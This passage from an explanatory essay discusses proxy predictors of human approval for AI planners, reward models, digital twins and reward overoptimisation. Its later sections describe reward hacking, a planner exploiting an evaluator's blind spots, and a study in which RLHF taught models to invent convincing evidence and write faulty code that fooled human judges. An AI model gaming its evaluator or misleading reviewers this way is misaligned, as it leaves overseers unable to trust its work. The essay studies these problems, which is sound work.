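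If this is right, removing human models protects people from manipulation but leaves most of the danger. It may even make harmful plans harder to avoid, because the planner can't predict which ones people would object to. A very powerful version of the transit planner might divert a river to shorten a tram line without accounting for the people living downstream.

But this argument is incomplete without an account of when a search becomes dangerous. Chess programs search well for ways to win, but they don't acquire laboratories or threaten their opponents, because they consider only moves on the board, whereas a plan to cure cancer or start a large company involves the outside world. The argument is therefore strongest for difficult tasks with many possible real-world actions, and critics have questioned whether searching for a cancer cure is already dangerous. An ordinary transit planner's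 search among 50 possible links probably isn't, because none of its options includes an action like diverting a river.

The objection is also compatible with restricting what a planner thinks about. Some people who consider powerful searches dangerous still want AI systems to avoid dangerous subjects whenever a task doesn't require them. They would see a ban on human models as one precaution among many, most useful where reviewers could recognise a harmful plan as long as nothing misled them.

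### Related experiments

Researchers have tried to keep language models ignorant of other dangerous subjects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, describes the Deep Ignorance project, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. In a follow-up, Rathi and Radford removed individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. This eliminated the unwanted ability with less damage to useful ones, and it worked better in larger models.

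These results show that filtering can be practical for a narrow subject, but human behaviour is a broad one. Even for narrow subjects, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers can't easily be sure they have removed every relevant document from such large collections. Early evidence suggests that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simpler ones, such as writing offensive text. Predicting that residents will object to losing their homes is probably one of the simpler abilities. Planning a long campaign to deceive them is more complex, so filtering might do more to prevent it.

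*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also offers some evidence on whether engineers could remove theory of mind from a finished model. It identified the parameters that matter most for theory of mind in language models. Disturbing as few as 0.001% of these parameters made the models significantly worse at theory of mind, but it also impaired their general understanding of language. These parameters were closely connected with how a model tracks word positions, so the experiment may have damaged an ability that any reading task needs.

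*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) looked for a more specific connection, and reports evidence that language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what somebody means in context). A planner without these mechanisms might therefore misunderstand its instructions. For example, if an official said that a route past the school "might be a bit awkward", the planner might not realise that she wanted a different route.

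Other researchers would rather measure or limit theory of mind than ban it. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose including it in safety tests. They found that a series of openly available models had improved at reading comprehension without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) suggest making models unlearn selected information or adjusting their internal activity, to keep the useful parts of theory of mind while reducing the risks. These proposals would require engineers to separate useful knowledge of people from dangerous knowledge.

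A direct test of the audit argument would compare two transit planners, one trained with information about people and one without. The same reviewers would judge designs from both, and a detailed simulation or the performance of networks that cities built would show which designs were good. Researchers could then replace the invented pass rates in the audit calculation with measured ones.

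## Proxy predictors of acceptance and how accurate they are

The chances of acceptance in the transit example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are invented too. To estimate such numbers without asking the council, a real planner would need a proxy predictor. Engineers could build one from people's judgements of past plans, from logs of the suggestions people took, or from the large amount of text in which people approve or disapprove of things. They could have a language model answer as if it were a particular resident. Or they could use a measure that doesn't involve people, such as how much of the city a plan would permanently change.

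These sources contain different information, so the predictors make mistakes on different plans. To compare the predictors, suppose that besides plan A, which involves demolition, there is a plan B that takes parking spaces from a shopping street and a plan C that only repaints some lanes for buses.

### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that reads a plan, or any other text, and outputs one number for how much people would like it. People find it hard to give consistent marks, so engineers usually show them two plans and ask which is better. The model assumes that the chance of somebody preferring plan i to plan j depends only on the gap between their scores, r_i and r_j:

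P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss on each comparison:

loss = −log P(the chosen plan is preferred to the rejected one)

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen plan a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen plan scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so the model changes most on pairs where it scored the chosen plan far below the other.

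A reward model trained on comparisons can learn that residents prefer plan C to B and B to A without learning whether they would accept any of the three. Its predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, and adding 100 to every score leaves those gaps the same. Engineers can fix this by including "build nothing" among the options. If 10% of residents choose A over nothing, 60% choose B and 90% choose C, and "nothing" scores 0, the plans score about −2.2, 0.4 and 2.2. The model also predicts that 93% of residents would prefer B to A, which the engineers can check with a survey.

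Pooling everyone's comparisons hides disagreement. In one city, 60% of residents might always choose B over C and the rest always choose C. In another, every resident might choose B six times in ten. Both cities would produce the same data and the same gap of 0.4 between the scores, but only the first would have a large minority firmly opposed to B.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes a way to measure whose opinions a reward model reflects. The method uses the model to score each possible answer to a survey question, converts the scores into a distribution of opinion, and compares that with the answers of real respondents and of particular demographic groups. The closeness of the match seemed to vary between reward models, so engineers would have to check each one separately.

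The reward model would probably give plan A a low score if some of the plans the reviewers had seen involved demolition. Otherwise, it might score A highly because A's short travel times resemble those of popular schemes.

### Logs of accepted and rejected suggestions

Logs take little extra effort to collect because people produce them during ordinary work. A route finder can record which detours drivers take, and a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers keep. Such logs can be enough to predict what people will accept when a decision comes up thousands of times a day, such as which box to use for an order. The algorithm that predicted when Alibaba's packers would switch boxes is one example.

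A log only covers plans that somebody proposed. If the city's old planner never proposed a line through a neighbourhood, the log contains no refusals of such lines, so nobody can use it to predict a refusal of plan A. The log would be much more useful for plan C, because cities often repaint lanes.

Logs also leave out people's reasons. A driver may ignore a good detour because she needs petrol. A programmer may accept a suggestion and rewrite nearly all of it an hour later, but the log would still show it as accepted.

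### Simulated respondents and general text

A language model can answer as a particular person if its instructions describe that person. Some researchers supply only a few demographic facts. Others build a "digital twin" from more detail, such as the person's answers to hundreds of survey questions or the transcript of a long interview. Engineers can ask a twin about a plan unlike any the city has seen. The twin of somebody who lives in the path of plan A might object to losing her home, but only if the description includes where she lives.

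Drexler expected in 2019 that machine learning could produce broad models of approval from text. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that nearly everything people have written is about somebody doing something and others having opinions about it. Drexler proposes sources such as news, advice columns, sitcoms, court records and moral philosophy. He also suggests inviting the public to try to fool the model with difficult cases, which would give it imaginative examples to learn from.

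A model like this would predict that people will object to losing their homes, so it would flag plan A in almost any city. It would be less useful for plan B, because it would lack data on how many of this city's shoppers drive. Drexler wants to use such models for common-sense defaults, which more specific information could refine. He thinks the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A model for those tasks would have to account for how much people's preferences differ and what they think of each other's preferences.

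### Measures that never mention people

AI safety researchers have proposed several measures of a plan's side effects that need no data about opinions. One of them, relative reachability, penalises a plan for making possible future states of the world harder to reach:

penalty = average over states s of max(0, R₀(s) − R₁(s))

R₀(s) is how easily the city could reach state s if the planner did nothing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R₁(s) is how easily it could after the plan. Suppose the planner considers ten future states, all fully reachable today, and the old neighbourhood still stands in four of them. Plan A rules out those four, so its penalty is 0.4. The city could restore the parking spaces and repaint the lanes at any time, so B and C both have a penalty of 0.

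This measure flags plan A without any information about the residents. But it doesn't account for the council being four times as likely to refuse B as C, because losing parking annoys people even when it's reversible. It would also penalise demolishing an empty warehouse that nobody would miss, if that ruled out as many states as plan A. Engineers could give more weight to the states people care about, but they would need to know which states those are.

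Another measure, attainable utility preservation, scores a plan by how much it changes the planner's ability to achieve a set of other goals, which the engineers can choose more or less arbitrarily. It penalises gains as well as losses, so a plan that gave the transit agency control of every street would score badly because it would make many goals easier to achieve. The measure would miss a noisy tram depot if the depot hardly affected the planner's ability to achieve the chosen goals.

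Drexler suggests a connection between side-effect measures and predictors of approval. A planner that tries to minimise significant side effects needs some idea of which effects are significant, and a model of what people approve of implies a model of what they regard as significant. The side-effect measure could list the changes a plan would make, and the approval model could then pick out those that matter to people.

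### Whose answer the planner needs

A forecast that 60% of residents approve of plan B implies very different chances of acceptance depending on who decides. The figures in the table hold if each decision-maker is a randomly chosen resident who votes independently of the others.

| Who decides | Chance that plan B passes |
|---|---|
| One official | 0.60 |
| Five officials, by majority | 0.68 |
| Twenty-five council members, by majority | 0.85 |
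| The whole city, by referendum | Almost 1 |
| Five officials who must all agree | 0.08 |

For the referendum, the planner only needs an accurate population forecast, and an error of five points wouldn't change the predicted result. For the single official, it needs a predictor that can distinguish between individuals, because even a perfect population forecast leaves it almost as uncertain as before.

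Researchers usually measure this ability by the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people, which is 0 if the predictions carry no information about who will say yes and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose a predictor correctly expects 60% of officials to approve of plan B, and its predictions for individual officials have a correlation of 0.2 with their real answers. Of the officials it expects to say yes, 68% do, as do 48% of those it expects to say no. Its predictions are right about 62% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing yes.

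In the earlier example with a single proposal, a perfectly reliable poll about B was worth 14.4, but a prediction from this predictor is worth only about 1. A predicted no lowers B's average result from 42 to 33.6, so the planner gains only a little by switching to C, which brings 36. If the correlation were below about 0.14, the planner would propose B whatever the prediction, and the prediction would be worth nothing.

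### What the studies of simulated people found

Forecasts for populations can be fairly good. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions from surveys of a familiar kind, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6% for the very simple guess that each group answers like the country as a whole. The simulation therefore reduces the error by about a fifth, and it needs no interviews. It would probably be good enough to forecast a referendum on plan B, unless the vote was close.

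The results for individuals are much weaker. Several studies use the digital twins introduced in *Twin-2K-500* (2025). The researchers asked more than 2,000 people in the United States over 500 questions and used the answers to predict how each person would answer other questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate on average, or 87.7% as accurate as people were at repeating their own earlier answers.

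Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether LLM digital twins could replace some of the people in a study. They reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments in which two groups saw different versions of a task. For each experiment, they compared the difference between the groups in the human data with the difference in the twin data. They also checked whether the twins predicted which people would be above or below their own group's average. The table shows three of the experiments, with differences measured in standard deviations.

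| Experiment | Difference among people | Difference among twins | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

In the framing experiment, the twins came close to the average effect but gave essentially no information about individuals. Twins like these could help a city predict whether a rewritten leaflet would raise support for plan B, but not decide which council members to send it to. In the proportion dominance experiment, the twins gave their best information about individuals but got the direction of the average effect wrong, so neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

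Weak predictions about individuals also limit how much twins can improve a survey. Suppose that twins of 10,000 residents give plan B 70% approval. The city then asks 200 of these residents directly, and 62% approve, compared with the 72% their twins predicted. The twins overestimated approval by 10 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the city is 60%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the twins' average error even if they can't predict which residents approve, but it makes the estimate more precise only if they can. In the best case, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of about the square of the correlation between the twins' predictions and the residents' answers. At a correlation of 0.2, the 200 real answers become as informative as about 208. Giving the twins' predictions full weight, as in this example, can make the estimate less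 precise than the 200 answers alone.

Wang and colleagues found that the twins couldn't make up for the missing 10% of participants in a study that had recruited the other 90%. In a more favourable test, models predicted how Democrats and Republicans see each other from information that included each person's party. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. Newer models generally came closer to the average human results than older ones from the same developers, but one of the three newer models was slightly worse at telling people apart.

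A small number of real answers corrected much of the average error. Before correction, the older model GPT-4.1-mini missed the human results by an average of 46.6 points. Correcting it with 25 human answers reduced the error to 15.0 points, and using 500 reduced it to 3.5. These figures compare the model with the original human study, because the people it was simulating had never answered these questions.

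In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited back the people on whom the Twin-2K-500 digital twins were based for 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the real answer, with 1 for a perfect prediction.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
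|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers reach, and adding more than 500 questions to 14 demographic facts barely improved it. The extra information improved the correlation more clearly, although 0.20 is still low. Correlations were lower still for political questions and for questions where people might give the socially desirable answer. A council member's view of a tram line could involve both.

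The twins' averages were also off, typically by about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Some errors had a consistent direction. The twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than the people they represented and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, so a transit agency should be careful with a prediction that residents will welcome an expensive plan designed by a computer. Twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. If the neighbourhood in the path of plan A is poor, the predictions may be worst for the residents with the most to lose.

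Another common error is that simulated people resemble each other too much. The twins' answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Suppose every resident, given the model's information about them, has a 60% chance of approving of plan B. If each simulated resident gives the most likely answer, all of them will approve. The prediction is reasonable for each person but wrongly implies that the city is unanimous. This is a risk for studies such as *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, in which simulated communities vote on fares and taxes.

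*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results for individuals. An AI system interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their life stories and their views on social issues. They also filled in surveys and played games for money. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

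| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer is three-quarters as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers, and adding demographic facts hardly helps. Using interviews and surveys together closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap, so they add real knowledge about individuals. An interview cut to a fifth of its length still gave 67.1% accuracy.

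Park and colleagues found no such gain in the games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share or whether to trust another player. Simulations that used the interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than simulations that used demographic facts, and none did better than guessing the average choice every time. An official's vote on plan B also has consequences, so a model that predicts her survey answers well might still predict her vote poorly.

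The two studies of individuals also asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers about subjects such as religion, family and politics, where a person's other answers can be very informative, although they removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng and colleagues mostly tested new situations, and switching to other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. A proposed tram line is a new situation, but an official's views on taxes and cars are long-standing, so the accuracy for plan B might fall between those of the two studies.

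Building such a twin also takes a lot of data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that both projects collected data specifically for their twins, and that no published study had yet built twins from the kinds of records companies already hold. An official who agreed to a two-hour interview could tell the planner what she thinks of plan B. The interview is worthwhile if the planner will later need to predict her answers to many other questions.

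### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers have used a predictor to choose a proposal and then let people vote on it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that writes statements on which a group of people can agree. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

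1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model reads one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the statements. It does this for everyone in the group.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election. The counting method prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.
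5. The group members rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the group ranks those.

The personalised reward model avoids the pooling problem described earlier because it makes a separate prediction for each person. It learned from the rankings people gave in earlier rounds.

How the predictions are combined also affects the result. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), an earlier version of this work, used predicted levels of agreement. Suppose four people would give a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give another statement 5. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but the second is better for the least satisfied member. The 2022 system could be set to favour either. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which avoid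 having to compare how strongly different people feel. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that scores might also reward people who exaggerate. The disadvantage of rankings in cases like plan A is that they give equal weight to a resident who would lose her home and one who finds the trams ugly, if both put A last.

To test the system, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. According to the 2026 account, the researchers also removed or changed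 parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of its statements.

This is good evidence that a predictor of acceptance can help choose proposals that people prefer. It is weaker evidence that the predictor's individual predictions are accurate, because a system could often pick a popular statement while getting many individual rankings wrong. Agreeing with a statement also requires no sacrifice. The same groups might have been much harder to please if adopting the winning statement had meant closing a street.

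People's criticisms improved the statements further. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the system sometimes revised its statement without seeing the criticisms. People ranked the revisions higher when the system had seen the criticisms, which therefore contained information that the predictor had not inferred from the original opinions. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but revising them in response to criticism gave the minority more weight than that.

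### Asking when concern is likely and approval is uncertain

Drexler's rule for combining prediction with consultation depends on predicting whether people would be concerned about an option and whether they would approve of it. He expects an imperfect model to predict concern more reliably than approval. This is plausible, because people who disagree about a plan can still agree that it matters. If half the residents love plan B and half hate it, a model may be unable to predict whether one official would approve of it, but could still predict fairly reliably that she would want to be consulted. The studies of digital twins weren't designed to test whether concern is easier to predict than approval, so this remains an assumption.

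Under this rule, the planner could change the shade of blue on the bus stops without asking, even if it had no idea whether people would like the new one. It would drop plan A if it were confident that people would object to the demolition. It would ask about plan B, because the parking spaces matter to people and a 0.6 chance of approval leaves a lot of doubt. Drexler also suggests pooling people's advice to many copies of a system, so that each person answers fewer questions. For a transit planner, pooling would work better with questions about wheelchair ramps than with questions about one city's shopping street.

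The rule only helps if the predictor reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 small decisions, and 50 of them are likely to concern people. The predictor reports low confidence on 15 of these, so the planner asks about them. It reports high confidence on the other 35 but is wrong about seven, perhaps because its simulated residents give more pro-technology answers than real ones do. Nobody would see those seven errors before the planner acted on them. If the planner also asked about ten of the 35 at random, it would have a 93% chance of finding at least one error.

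## What happens when plans are selected by a proxy predictor

A planner that searches adopts the plan its predictor scores highest, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the predictor has overrated it. Checking a random sample of decisions shows how often the predictor is wrong about ordinary plans, but the error rate may be different for the plans the planner adopts.

Suppose that one possible transit scheme in 10,000 has a serious flaw that the predictor scores as a strength. The scheme might describe a demolition as "site preparation", a phrase that appeared in the predictor's training data only in popular plans for parks. A test on 500 randomly chosen schemes would probably include none with such a flaw, so the predictor could get a perfect mark. A search through a million schemes would include about a hundred. If those score higher than all the others, the search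 will select one of them.

### The mild case

Selection does the least damage when the predictor's errors follow a normal distribution and have nothing to do with a plan's real worth. Let V be a plan's true value and S its proxy score, both measured in standard deviations from the average plan, and let r be the correlation between them across plans. If V and S are jointly normal, then

V = r·S + √(1 − r²)·E

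Here E is the part of the value that the score carries no information about. It averages 0 whatever the score is, so choosing the plan with the highest S leaves E at 0 on average. The expected value of the chosen plan is therefore

r·m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. A perfect predictor has an r of 1 and gains m(n), so an imperfect one gains r times as much.

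| Plans searched | Gain at r = 1 | Gain at r = 0.71 | Gain at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.97 |

In the middle column, the errors vary as much as the true values do, so r is 1/√2. Searching ten plans with that predictor gains more than searching a million with the predictor with r = 0.2, so in this case improving the predictor is usually better than lengthening the search. The correlations of about 0.2 for digital twins are across people rather than plans, so they can't be used as r here.

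The winning plan's true value will still be lower than its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for this case. The real share of a plan's excess over the average score equals the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of the true values and the errors. When the two variances are equal, half the excess is real, so the best of 100 plans would have a score of 3.55 and a true value of 1.77. Even so, a longer search never makes the result worse.

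That changes if the candidates include the flawed schemes. Suppose each flawed scheme has a true value of −5 and outscores every ordinary scheme, and that r is 0.71 among the ordinary schemes.

| Plans searched | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −2.16 |

The predictor is equally accurate on ordinary plans in every row. Only the length of the search differs.

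### When large errors are not rare enough

The flawed schemes are a crude version of a more general problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study it in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and show that the effect of searching for ever higher scores depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it being larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

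Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a plan scores 10. If errors have the same distribution as values, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. If the density of large errors is instead inversely proportional to the cube of their size, the second combination is over 30,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score is mainly evidence of a very large error.

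Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of plans that score above a threshold falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises, so the search gains nothing. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

Engineers often try to contain errors by keeping a trained system close to the original one. They measure the distance with the KL divergence:

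KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence measures how much the trained system's chances of producing each output differ from the original system's. Suppose the original system produces a certain plan one time in a million, and the predictor wrongly gives that plan a score of 1,000. A trained system that produces the plan 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 that results from picking the better of two random plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a system can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0.

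They also tested two openly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They found some text with unusually high scores, but a system that used the best of it 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average score, with a divergence of about 13. However, the proof that light-tailed errors are safe assumes that errors are independent of true value, which is probably false in practice.

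An acceptance model that outputs a probability can't make enormous errors, because its score stays between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. But the problem can return if the planner multiplies this probability by an estimate of worth that has no upper limit. A bounded score can still mislead a search, since the flawed schemes only had to outrank the others.

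### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a system optimises a proxy for it. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements of about 90,000 pairs of responses, optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

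They compared two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, step by step, towards responses that the proxy scores highly. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

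R is the gain over the original system. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first in the best-of-n curve, and b sets how strongly further optimisation offsets that rise. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is 0. The gain there is a²/(4b), and it falls back to 0 at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best n would be about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), by the same calculation.

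Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Adding a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

True reward eventually fell as the proxy score rose. In the mild case it would have kept rising, so the proxies must have had errors of a worse kind. How far true reward would fall with human judges is less certain, because the gold model also had weaknesses.

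### Revisions since 2022

This problem can appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of true reward. By analogy, removing a planner's explicit acceptance model wouldn't protect it from overoptimisation if its training still favoured plans that people had accepted.

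*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a range of methods that select among finished outputs, true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, as well as rise and then fall. The engineers therefore need some measurements of true value to know which pattern applies.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

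√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. In best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of plans worth searching grows no faster than the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the comparisons had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a formula that used log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0% versus 99.2%). The gold judgements again came from a model, and the researchers list tests with real people as future work.

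Their theory treats the problem as choosing among normally distributed values from noisy comparisons, which is very close to the mild case. It sets a limit on the gain but doesn't by itself predict the later fall in true reward.

Another approach is to lower the proxy's scores for plans whose value is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this principle, called pessimism, to best-of-n sampling. As the number of responses grew, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while the pessimistic version kept improving. The disadvantage for a planner is that a good plan unlike anything the city has built would also score lower.

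### Turner's argument against optimising an evaluator

These results concern how hard a system optimises a proxy. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to making the proxy an agent's goal at all. In his running example, builders who want an agent to make diamonds give it the goal of finding the plan that a smart person would expect to produce the most diamonds. A plan that produces no diamonds but completely fools that person would then count as a success. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to seek such a plan, even if it consults the same person's judgement when making decisions.

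Even an evaluator that is right about nearly every plan would not be good enough for the first agent, which uses its intelligence to find the exceptions. The more capable the agent is, the better the evaluator has to be. In the transit example, discovering that the predictor rates plans higher when they contain the phrase "site preparation" would help a planner whose only goal is a high predicted chance of acceptance, but not one whose goal is a good tram service for residents.

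One reply is that every planner chooses plans using some prediction. The second planner also has to estimate how good each tram service would be, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate can be wrong in the same way, so the two planners may differ only in how well their evaluators detect tricks. An evaluator with time to reflect might give a low rating to any plan it could tell would deceive it.

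Turner answers that training shapes which plans an agent thinks of, as well as how it rates them. An agent rewarded for getting high ratings will have learned a lot about the evaluator, and might propose studying the evaluator's code. An agent rewarded for making diamonds will mostly think of plans about diamonds. It may overrate some of these plans by accident, but it isn't looking for ways to deceive itself.

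Critics accept much of this but ask how engineers would train the second kind of agent. Engineers could give a planner a goal of its own that is close to the one they intended but still wrong, just as a child who is supposed to value learning might instead come to value hard challenges, and enrol in harder and harder courses while their grades fall. The dispute is therefore partly about whether it is harder to make an evaluator that an agent can't fool or to give an agent the right goal. Critics also object that a planner facing a new task, with no examples to copy and no chance to practise, has to optimise some learned estimate of what is good.

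Turner's distinction matters less for a planner that picks from a fixed list of schemes, because it can choose a scheme the predictor misjudges only if that scheme is already on the list. If builders train a planner on the predictor's scores, it can learn to write schemes that the predictor misjudges.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimising a proxy for human judgement would fool people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on the scores of a reward model fitted to people's ratings. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes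 for each. The researchers then compared these verdicts with the correct ones.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

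The share of correct outputs barely changed. People judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its answers, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often.

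This is the most direct evidence that selection by a proxy can weaken human judgement as a check, but the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge arguments only by whether they sounded right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

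Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could reason before answering, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original training. When they put the missing-information faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people.

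The original researchers defended their design in a reply included in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*. They said that many developers shorten inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

So we can't use the experiment to estimate how often ordinary training misleads people. It is better evidence about a proxy that lacks the facts that determine whether an output is good. An acceptance model may well be in that position. If it were trained on council votes and the leaflets that residents received, but not on the engineering reports, it could learn which schemes sound good but not which ones work.

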